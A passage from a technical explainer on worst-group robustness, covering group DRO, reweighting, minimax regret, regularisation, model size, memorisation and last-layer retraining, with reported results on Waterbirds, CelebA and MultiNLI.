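Most of these results assume that the program can get fresh examples from any group whenever it wants them. Nobody can do that with the 56 waterbirds on land. Training goes through the same images again and again, and the guarantee then covers the loss on those images rather than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues also analyse the case where each group has a fixed supply. With n_i examples in group i and n_min in the smallest, one of their methods brings the error on group i down to the order of

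$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_{\min}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Big)\log m$$

With group sizes like those in Waterbirds, and ignoring constants, this is more than four times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and a better algorithm can't make up for the missing examples.

### Group DRO and fixed weights

Reweighting is simpler than group DRO, so if some fixed set of weights led to the same model, a developer could use those weights and train as usual.

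Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of models and distributions are convex and compact (closed and bounded). Under these conditions, the group DRO solution is a minimiser of the expected loss under some distribution Q* in the uncertainty set. The order of the minimum and the maximum also makes no difference, so the best model and the worst distribution form a saddle point, where changing only the model cannot lower the expected loss and changing only the distribution cannot raise it.

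For example, a model with a single parameter θ might have a loss of θ² on group A and 4(θ − 1)² on group B. The larger of the two losses is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44. Ordinary training arrives at the same θ if A has a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3. With equal weights, it arrives at θ = 0.8, where the loss is 0.64 on A and 0.16 on B. The right weights depend on how steeply each loss changes near the solution, so a developer who doesn't know the solution can't calculate them.

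For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6. Whatever the weights, the weighted loss is lowest at one of two other parameter values, where the worst loss is 1.0. Ordinary training leads to these values because a low loss on one point can more than offset a high loss on the other in the average. For instance, losses of 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is lower than the average when both losses are 0.6. Some weights may still make the DRO solution a stationary point, but a stationary point need not be a minimum.

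The researchers also compared the methods in practice, using a ResNet-50 (an image network) for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT (a language model) for MultiNLI. The upweighting method sampled every group with equal probability, which on average has the same effect as weighting each group by the inverse of its size. For all three methods, they chose the weight penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation due to test set size in brackets.

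| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| | Average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| | Average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |
| | Average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |

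On the image datasets, upweighting alone achieves more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO still leads by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but these leads are only about 2 and 1.5 times the standard deviations, respectively, which reflect uncertainty from the test sets but not variation between training runs. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, an adjustment that puts more emphasis on small groups, although the researchers limited the search over it to keep the comparison fair.

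The clearest evidence for adaptive weights comes from MultiNLI, where upweighting did slightly worse than ERM and group DRO did 11.3 points better. Entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the training pairs, so when upweighting gives all six groups the same probability, each of these pairs appears about 23 times as often. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, raises a group's weight only while its loss is high.

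These results required validation data with group labels and regularisation strong enough to stop the models from fitting all the training data. The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training data.

### Groups whose loss cannot fall

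Group DRO compares groups by their loss, which can be high simply because a group is inherently hard. The weight on such a group keeps rising without lowering its loss, and the model stops improving on groups where improvement is possible.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that must estimate the means of two groups with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. In the first group, every value is 0.1. In the second, half of the values are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5, and even the correct mean has an expected squared error of 0.25.

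| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because it has the lower worst-group loss. This choice lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 and raises it on the constant group by 0.21.

Regret is the loss on a group minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that group. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss:

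$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^{*}\big], \qquad L_g^{*} = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

This objective, called minimax regret, chooses 0.3. Subtracting the baseline L_g* removes the part of the loss that no model can avoid.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret makes the worse choice. Here ε is a very small positive number.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
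|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects model 2, because its worst regret is smaller by ε. Group DRO selects model 3, which is almost as good as model 2 on group 1 and far better on group 2. The difficulty is that the baseline for group 1 is a loss of zero, which only model 1 reaches, and model 1 fails completely on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could produce such baselines in practice.

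The baselines are also unknown, so a developer has to estimate them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical data, grouping patients who had the same combination of tests. Patients with fewer tests are often harder to diagnose, however much weight they get in training.

For each group, the program trains small models on part of the patients and measures their loss on the rest. It repeats this until every patient has been held out once, then averages the losses to estimate the group's baseline. The program chooses the type of model using a second split within each training part, because choosing and evaluating a model on the same patients would make the baseline too low. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error, since a baseline that is too high would hide part of the loss that training could remove.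 During the main training, the exponent in the weight update contains the group's loss minus its baseline.

Konti and colleagues tested the method by predicting cardiovascular disease from a national health survey. They assigned different measurements to three groups so that the baselines would differ, at 0.25, 0.29 and 0.32. The largest gap between a group's loss and its baseline was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the other methods. The method has other components, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the baselines. From separate tests, they conclude that subtracting the baselines helps when the groups' best losses differ and the estimates are reliable.

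The estimates were unreliable for heart patients from four hospitals. In the version where no two hospitals shared a measurement, the method did worse than its competitors, with a gap of 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for sampling error reduced its baseline from 0.237 to 0.027, which made almost all of its loss look avoidable. The weights depend only on differences between groups, so an equal error in every baseline would do no harm. But sampling error is largest in small groups, which are often the ones group DRO is meant to protect.

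Zhang and colleagues avoid baselines and minimise the average loss of the k worst groups. No group can have a weight above 1/k, so one noisy group can't dominate training. With k = 1 this is group DRO, and with k = m it is a plain average over the groups. The developer has to guess how many groups are unusually noisy, and the objective no longer guarantees the lowest possible loss for the worst group.

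### When one group takes all the weight

Weight can also collapse onto one or two groups without irreducible noise, for instance because the step size is too large or the batches are small. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a run with nine groups in which an extreme setting put more than 94% of the weight on two of them and none on another. With the default settings, the two largest weights were about 25% each. The extreme setting is a problem because several other groups may also do badly on new data, and training largely ignores them.

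A common remedy is to penalise weights that are far from equal. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and the uniform distribution u:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\Big[\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\Big]$$

For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/λ). With losses of 0.2 and 1.5, the second group gets 53% of the weight at λ = 10, 79% at λ = 1 and practically all of it at λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore gives group DRO, and a large λ gives every group the same weight, as upweighting does. The penalty makes training less erratic but changes the objective, since lower loss on other groups can now offset higher loss on the worst group.

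The penalty has this effect only if it is part of the maximisation. Johnny and colleagues instead add it to the loss that trains the model and leave the weight update unchanged. Their penalty, multiplied by a strength α, depends only on the weights, so in their equations as written it affects neither the model's parameters nor the weights, and α should make no difference.

Their results do differ, but without a clear pattern. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, was averaged over the diagnoses and both sexes. It was 0.804 without the penalty, 0.759 at α = 0.1, 0.787 at 0.3, 0.815 at 0.5 and 0.787 at 1.0. Unless the code differs from the equations, these differences are probably variation between training runs, which would be large with five training scans in the smallest group. The reported advantage of α = 0.5 is therefore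 weak evidence for the penalty.

A penalty also has a strength that the developer must choose, typically by training a separate model for each candidate value. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) instead learns the strength during training. Its penalty is the squared distance between the weights and equal weights. An inner problem fits the network's final layer to the training data for a given strength, and an outer problem adjusts the strength and the rest of the network to reduce the worst-group loss on validation data. This avoids the repeated training but still requires validation data with group labels.

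### Worst-group training with privacy

Privacy requirements can counteract the group weights. Differential privacy guarantees that replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any training result. The standard method clips each example's gradient (its contribution to the parameter update) to a maximum length, then adds random noise.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) points out that clipping can undo the weighting. An algorithm that samples uniformly from the whole dataset has to multiply a gradient from group g by q_g N/n_g, where q_g is the group's weight, N is the size of the dataset and n_g is the size of the group. For a waterbird on land with equal group weights, this factor is 0.25 × 4,795/56, or about 21. If the original gradient was already at the maximum length, clipping shrinks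 the enlarged gradient back to its original length.

Their method instead uses the weights to set how often each group is sampled. A group with 40% of the weight supplies 40% of each batch, so its gradients don't need to be scaled up. Sampling often from a small group would reveal more about its members, so the method clips their gradients more tightly to keep the privacy loss of each step the same. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than with earlier private methods, and average accuracy did not fall.

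The guarantee covers a person's features and label but doesn't conceal which group the person belongs to. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that a fixed privacy budget limits how much a group can contribute to each update, roughly in proportion to its size. Updates from other groups can therefore overwhelm those from an extremely small group, whatever weight the algorithm gives that group.

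## Why perfect training accuracy defeats the worst-group objective

Group DRO affects a model only through the losses on its training examples. An overparameterised network can bring all of these losses close to zero, and then minimising the largest group loss differs little from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues found this on two of their three datasets, where group DRO had almost no effect until they regularised the models strongly or stopped training early. Most earlier work on DRO used models that can't reach zero training loss, such as linear models with few parameters, so the problem had rarely come up.

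### Two objectives with the same solutions

Like its error rate, a group's average loss can't exceed the overall average divided by the group's share of the data. If α_min is the share of the smallest group, then

$$L_{\text{avg}} \;\le\; \max_{g} L_g \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{avg}}}{\alpha_{\min}}$$

The worst-group training loss is at most the average training loss divided by α_min, the smallest group's share of the training data, so it goes to zero whenever the average does. On Waterbirds, α_min is 1.17%, so a model with an average training loss of 0.0001 has a worst-group training loss of at most 0.0086.

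A model that fits every training example therefore minimises both objectives, and many models can do this. One might recognise the bird in every photograph, while another might rely on the background and have memorised the 240 exceptions. Both would have zero training loss in every group, but the second would fail on new photographs of waterbirds on land. Their performance differs only in the group generalisation gap, which neither objective includes, so neither favours the first model.

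The group weights lose their influence in the same way. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the losses on two groups have fallen to 0.001 and 0.01. Each update then changes the ratio between the two weights by a factor of exp(0.0009), so it takes about 770 updates to double. Even a doubled weight has little effect by then, because it multiplies a gradient that is almost zero.

By this argument, the two objectives have the same solutions, but the two training procedures may still reach different ones, because the group weights affect training early on, while the losses are high.

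### Standard settings, strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO in three settings, starting from pretrained networks each time. In the standard setting, they trained the image network with a weight penalty of λ = 0.0001, for 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and trained BERT with no weight penalty for 20 passes. In the strong-penalty setting, they raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, 10,000 and 1,000 times the standard value. In the early-stopping setting, they trained the image network for one pass and BERT for three.

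| Setting | Dataset | ERM, worst group, training | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, worst group, test | ERM, average test | Group DRO, average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
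| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard settings, every model correctly classified at least 99% of its worst group in training. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO then did little or no better than ERM at test. On Waterbirds it reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM, although the paper's text reports no improvement. The difference is too large to come from sampling error in 642 test images, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs, because the paper gives only one figure for each setting. It could also be a lasting effect of the group weights from early in training, which the zero-loss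 argument allows.

Strong regularisation raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and 86.7% on the image datasets, but lowered ERM's below its level with standard settings. Group DRO's average accuracy stayed close to that of ERM under the same setting, ranging from 0.9 points higher to 2.8 points lower. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped. None of the seven penalties tested for BERT, from 0.01 to 10, gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty.

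In some of the early-stopping results, group DRO scored higher on test data than on training data, which is odd. Its average training accuracy on Waterbirds was also low, at 80.1%, so the small size of the worst group can't fully explain this. The program probably recorded training accuracy throughout the single pass, while the model was still learning.

### Why regularisation hurts ERM

The strong penalty narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for both ERM and group DRO. On CelebA with standard settings, worst-group accuracy fell by about 59 points from training to test under either method. With the strong penalty, it fell by 2.6 points under ERM and 6.7 under group DRO.

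But a strongly regularised model can't fit every training example, and under ERM the errors fall mainly on small groups. On CelebA, worst-group training accuracy was 40.4% under ERM and 93.4% under group DRO, and little of this accuracy was lost on test data under either method. Regularisation helps here because it makes a group's training loss informative about its test loss, but the group benefits only if the objective keeps its training loss low.

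Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, describe a further way in which a penalty can harm ERM. They study linear regression in which the label y depends only on the core feature, plus noise, while the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with one from an unrelated example and calculate how far the output still varies with the original label:

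$$\mathcal{C} = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{spu}}),\; y\big)$$

For photographs of boats, this means putting a truck in front of the blue background and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". Without a penalty, and with more examples than parameters, 𝒞 is zero on average. As the penalty increases, 𝒞 first rises, then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs.

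𝒞 rises because a penalty on large weights favours features that can change the output a lot with a small weight. A uniform blue background is such a feature, since many pixels vary together. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under conditions that include a large number of examples per parameter, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where 𝒞 is still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore choose one that makes the model rely partly on the background. The proof covers regression with a squared loss, so it can explain only by analogy why ERM did so badly on Waterbirds under a strong penalty.

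### Adjusting for the size of the group

Even strong regularisation doesn't make the generalisation gap equal across groups. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

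$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\Big[L_g^{\text{train}}(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big]$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the developer chooses using validation data. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap, many of which shrink at this rate as the sample grows.

With C = 2, the adjustment is 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 for landbirds on land. If training makes the two adjusted losses equal, the unadjusted training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. Adding the same terms to ERM would not affect training, because they only add a constant to the average loss.

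On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of C was 2. At C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy went from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference well within the sampling error for 180 test images of blond men. The adjustment had less to correct on CelebA because the penalty had already made the gaps there more even.

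Group adjustments can't replace regularisation. If a model fits every training example perfectly, its worst-group adjusted loss is C/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the smallest group. This is the lowest value the objective can have, so all such models again minimise it.

### Smaller models with better worst-group accuracy

A developer can also prevent a perfect fit by using a smaller model. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size while reweighting the loss so that every group had the same total weight. On CelebA, they widened a ten-layer image network in steps, up to 96 times its smallest width. On Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. The table gives worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

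| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest width | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all training data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both datasets. Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, at more than 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

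The small models must have learned patterns that work reasonably well in every group. A large model could in principle learn the same patterns and then memorise the few training examples that don't fit them, which would give it zero training error and good accuracy on new data from every group. In these experiments, the large models instead learned patterns that worked for the majority and memorised the minority examples.

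### Fewer examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues propose that, among all the models that fit the training data, training tends towards those that memorise the fewest examples. They tested this on artificial data, where the label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1. Every example has 100 core numbers that depend on y and 100 spurious numbers that depend on a:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 I)$$

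The training set has 3,000 examples. In the standard version, a equals y in 90% of them, and the core numbers are much noisier than the spurious ones (σ²_core is 100 and σ²_spu is 1).

A rough count shows why a model can end up relying on the spurious numbers. Averaging the 100 spurious numbers gives the value of a almost without error, so a model that uses them to predict y only has to memorise the 300 minority examples. Averaging the 100 core numbers leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the wrong sign for about 16% of examples. A model that uses the core numbers therefore has to memorise about 476 examples from all groups. If half of the examples were in the minority, the first model would have to memorise 1,500 examples, while the second would still have to memorise about 476.

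The experimental results match this count. When 90% of the examples were in the majority, a small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error for large models levelled off at around 55%. When the majority and minority were equal in size, large models beat all the small ones. Large models also did best when the spurious numbers contained only noise.

Increasing model size raised the worst-group error only when the majority's share of the data and the spurious-core information ratio, σ²_core/σ²_spu, were both high enough. The ratio rises as the spurious feature becomes more informative relative to the core feature, and it is 100 in the standard version. When the majority share was 90%, the threshold for the ratio was about 1.

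### The cost of memorising in a linear model

To prove that this can happen, Sagawa and colleagues simplified the set-up to one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of pure noise features. The model is a linear classifier with weights w. With enough noise features it can separate the training data perfectly, and training on the logistic loss then leads to the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from its decision boundary. Apart from its scale, this classifier is the solution of

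$$\min_{w}\;\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

When N is large, the noise features of any two examples are almost orthogonal. The model can therefore memorise one example by adding weight in the direction of that example's noise, with practically no effect on its predictions for other examples. Each memorised example increases ‖w‖².

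Suppose the spurious feature equals a exactly and the model gives it a weight of 1. The value of y(w·x) is then 1 for every majority example, as required, but −1 for every minority example. The noise features have to add 2 for each of these, which increases ‖w‖² by 4/σ²_noise, where σ²_noise is the typical squared length of an example's noise. The total is

$$\|w\|^2 \approx 1 + \frac{4\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

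where n_min is the number of minority examples. A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, so its ‖w‖² is at least a constant times n/σ²_noise. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature gives smaller weights.

By the resulting theorem, a max-margin classifier with enough noise features misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group with high probability. Without noise features, reweighting brings that error below one quarter. However, the conditions are extreme. The minority can make up at most one example in 2,001 and must contain at least 100 examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000. In Waterbirds, by comparison, the minority groups make up 5% of 4,795 images. The theorem proves that memorisation can cause this failure, but the evidence that it does so on realistic data comes from the simulations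 and image experiments.

Sagawa and colleagues also point out that the spurious feature is always less noisy than the core feature in their artificial data. In real data, the core feature might be perfectly reliable but harder to compute, and training could still favour the spurious one.

### Discarding majority data

Reweighting doesn't change how many examples a model has to memorise, because a photograph with 20 times the usual weight still needs memorising only once. This holds exactly in the linear model, where the group weights don't appear in the max-margin problem, so reweighting and ERM produce the same classifier.

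Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA, less than 5% of each original dataset. The spurious attribute now disagrees with the label in half of the examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise half of the data. On the artificial data, subsampling leaves 300 minority and 300 majority examples. By the same rough count as before, a model would have to memorise 300 of these if it used the spurious numbers, but only about 95 if it used the core numbers.

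With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, which was the smallest, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Both average errors are much higher than the 4.6% ERM reached with the largest model.

Subsampling also depended less on regularisation. On Waterbirds and the artificial data, large subsampled models did reasonably well at most penalty strengths, while large reweighted models did so only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. A strong penalty didn't always remove the disadvantage of larger models. At λ = 0.1, small reweighted models still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the artificial data, though not on Waterbirds.

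### Weights that fade during training

The effect of weighting also fades in problems without spurious attributes. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks with weight ratios between classes of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually matched those of unweighted training. A penalty on large network parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not. They note that the effect of a given class weight is therefore hard to predict, since it depends on a seemingly unrelated penalty.

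Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this finding for fixed weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on the squared loss. If q_i is the current weight of example i and η the step size, each step changes the parameters by

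$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta \sum_{i} q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Every training step adds multiples of the training inputs x_i to θ, so the total change in θ is a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Training that reaches zero loss must end there, whatever weights the examples had along the way. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They still did with a weak penalty, but with a penalty 100 times stronger, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods arrived at different parameters.

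The result also holds for sufficiently wide neural networks trained on the squared loss, where the difference between the outputs of a reweighted model and an ERM model shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Zhai and colleagues also show that if a regularised model's training loss ends up below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. A penalty that leaves the training fit almost perfect can therefore change the outputs only slightly, which is consistent with the large values of λ needed on Waterbirds and CelebA.

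For classification, the cause is the shape of the logistic loss. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary, its loss falls roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin y(w·x). Multiplying the loss by 20 therefore has the same effect as reducing m by log 20, or about 3. This fixed shift matters when margins are small, but in a linear model that fits all the data, margins keep growing as training continues, and it becomes negligible.

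This explanation also suggests using a loss that falls off more slowly. If the loss is 1/m, a weight of 20 has the same effect as dividing m by 20, an effect that doesn't become negligible as m grows. Zhai and colleagues recommend losses of this kind, along with methods that give small groups a larger margin directly. They also suggest using more training data or a better starting point, such as a network pretrained on a large dataset, because in their theory the final model depends on the training inputs and the starting point but not on the weights in the loss.

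The theory assumes very long training and fully connected networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. A pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is neither fully connected nor that wide, and group DRO's 17-point improvement there shows that the objectives can lead to different models even at 100% training accuracy. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can make these methods work on some easier tasks, but they also cite two benchmark studies in which they rarely beat ERM on realistic problems, even with early stopping.

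### Whether larger models do worse

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of many depths and widths with ERM until training accuracy was close to 100%. In almost every setting, larger models did at least as well on the worst group as smaller ones, which seems to contradict the 2020 results.

The two papers trained their models differently. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower worst-group accuracy when the loss was reweighted, and that worst-group accuracy under ERM was poor at every size. Pham and colleagues used only ERM because they were interested in developers who can't reweight by group because they have no group labels. For these developers, choosing a larger model doesn't reduce worst-group accuracy. Developers with group labels may do better with a small reweighted model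 than with a large one, but Pham and colleagues still recommend that they use group DRO rather than ERM.

Pretraining seems to account for the cases where model size helped. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers, and larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI. Size made no clear difference on CelebA, or for networks trained from scratch on any dataset. Larger pretrained networks may do better because they start with better features, rather than because they have more capacity to fit the training data. Pham and colleagues left this open.

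The theory of Bombari and Mondelli offers a reason why size makes so little difference to networks trained from scratch. They analyse a two-layer model whose first layer is random and fixed, with many more parameters p than examples n. Its outputs are nearly the same as those of a linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

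where λ is the penalty that the developer sets, d is the number of core inputs (with an equal number of spurious ones), and μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and non-linear parts of the model's activation function. Even with λ = 0, the overparameterised model behaves as if it had a penalty, so it relies on the spurious feature to some extent. But with λ = 0 the formula no longer contains p. Once the model is very large, adding parameters should make it neither better nor worse.

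In newer pretrained models, greater size seems to help least on examples whose spurious attributes conflict with the label. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models trained on images and text, using UrbanCars, a dataset with several spurious attributes. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 among examples in which all of these attributes agreed with the label. It fell steadily as more attributes conflicted with the label, to 0.16 when all of them did. The amount of training data remained correlated with accuracy in every subgroup. The models also differ in other ways, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of size, but there is no sign that larger models do worse on the conflicting examples.

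## What the network has learnt: last-layer retraining and balanced data

A network that fails on waterbirds on land may never have learnt to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, or it may have learnt this but give the background more weight. The last layer computes each answer as a weighted sum of features, so in the second case the features are adequate and only their weights are bad. A developer can then repair an ordinary ERM model by retraining only the last layer, which takes far less computation than training the whole network with group DRO.

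### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then measuring worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
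| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the usual 95% correlation, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. With no minority examples in the training set, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 38.4%, but accuracy without backgrounds stayed at 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. In the balanced version, where the background is unrelated to the label, keeping the background lowered accuracy by less than three points, so most of the 20-point gap at 95% correlation comes from the correlation itself.

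All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have had features useful for recognising birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

### Where the core feature is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on Dominoes without pretraining. Dominoes is a set of artificial images with two halves. The top half is the spurious attribute and shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is the core feature, which always determines the label, and shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

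At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero in all three versions because the networks relied entirely on the top digit. Blacking out the top half does not reliably show what else a network has learnt, since a black area resembles a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. The researchers therefore trained a new logistic regression on the features from the final convolutional layer, using equal numbers of validation images from each group. If this simple classifier can predict the label on new images from every group, the features must contain the core information.

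When the spurious attribute predicted 95% or 99% of training labels, this classifier did almost as well as a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well on digits and clothes but failed on cars and trucks. Decoding failed only when the spurious attribute predicted every training label and the core feature was also much harder to learn. In that case, a network can reach zero loss without distinguishing cars from trucks, but it learnt to distinguish them when just 1% of the training examples conflicted with the spurious attribute.

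### Deep feature reweighting

The decoding test is also a repair method, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR). The developer

1. trains a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels,
2. discards the last layer and freezes the rest, so that the features φ(x) no longer change,
3. takes held-out data with group labels, keeps every example from the smallest group, and randomly selects the same number from each other group, and
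4. fits a new last layer to this balanced set D̂ by logistic regression.

For two classes, the last step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}} \ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x)+b,\; y\big) \;+\; \lambda\|w\|_1$$

The penalty λ‖w‖₁, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. The only setting to tune is the strength λ, which they choose by fitting on one half of the validation data and testing on the other. They then refit on the whole set.

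The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. "Balanced subset" means ERM after subsampling the groups to equal size.

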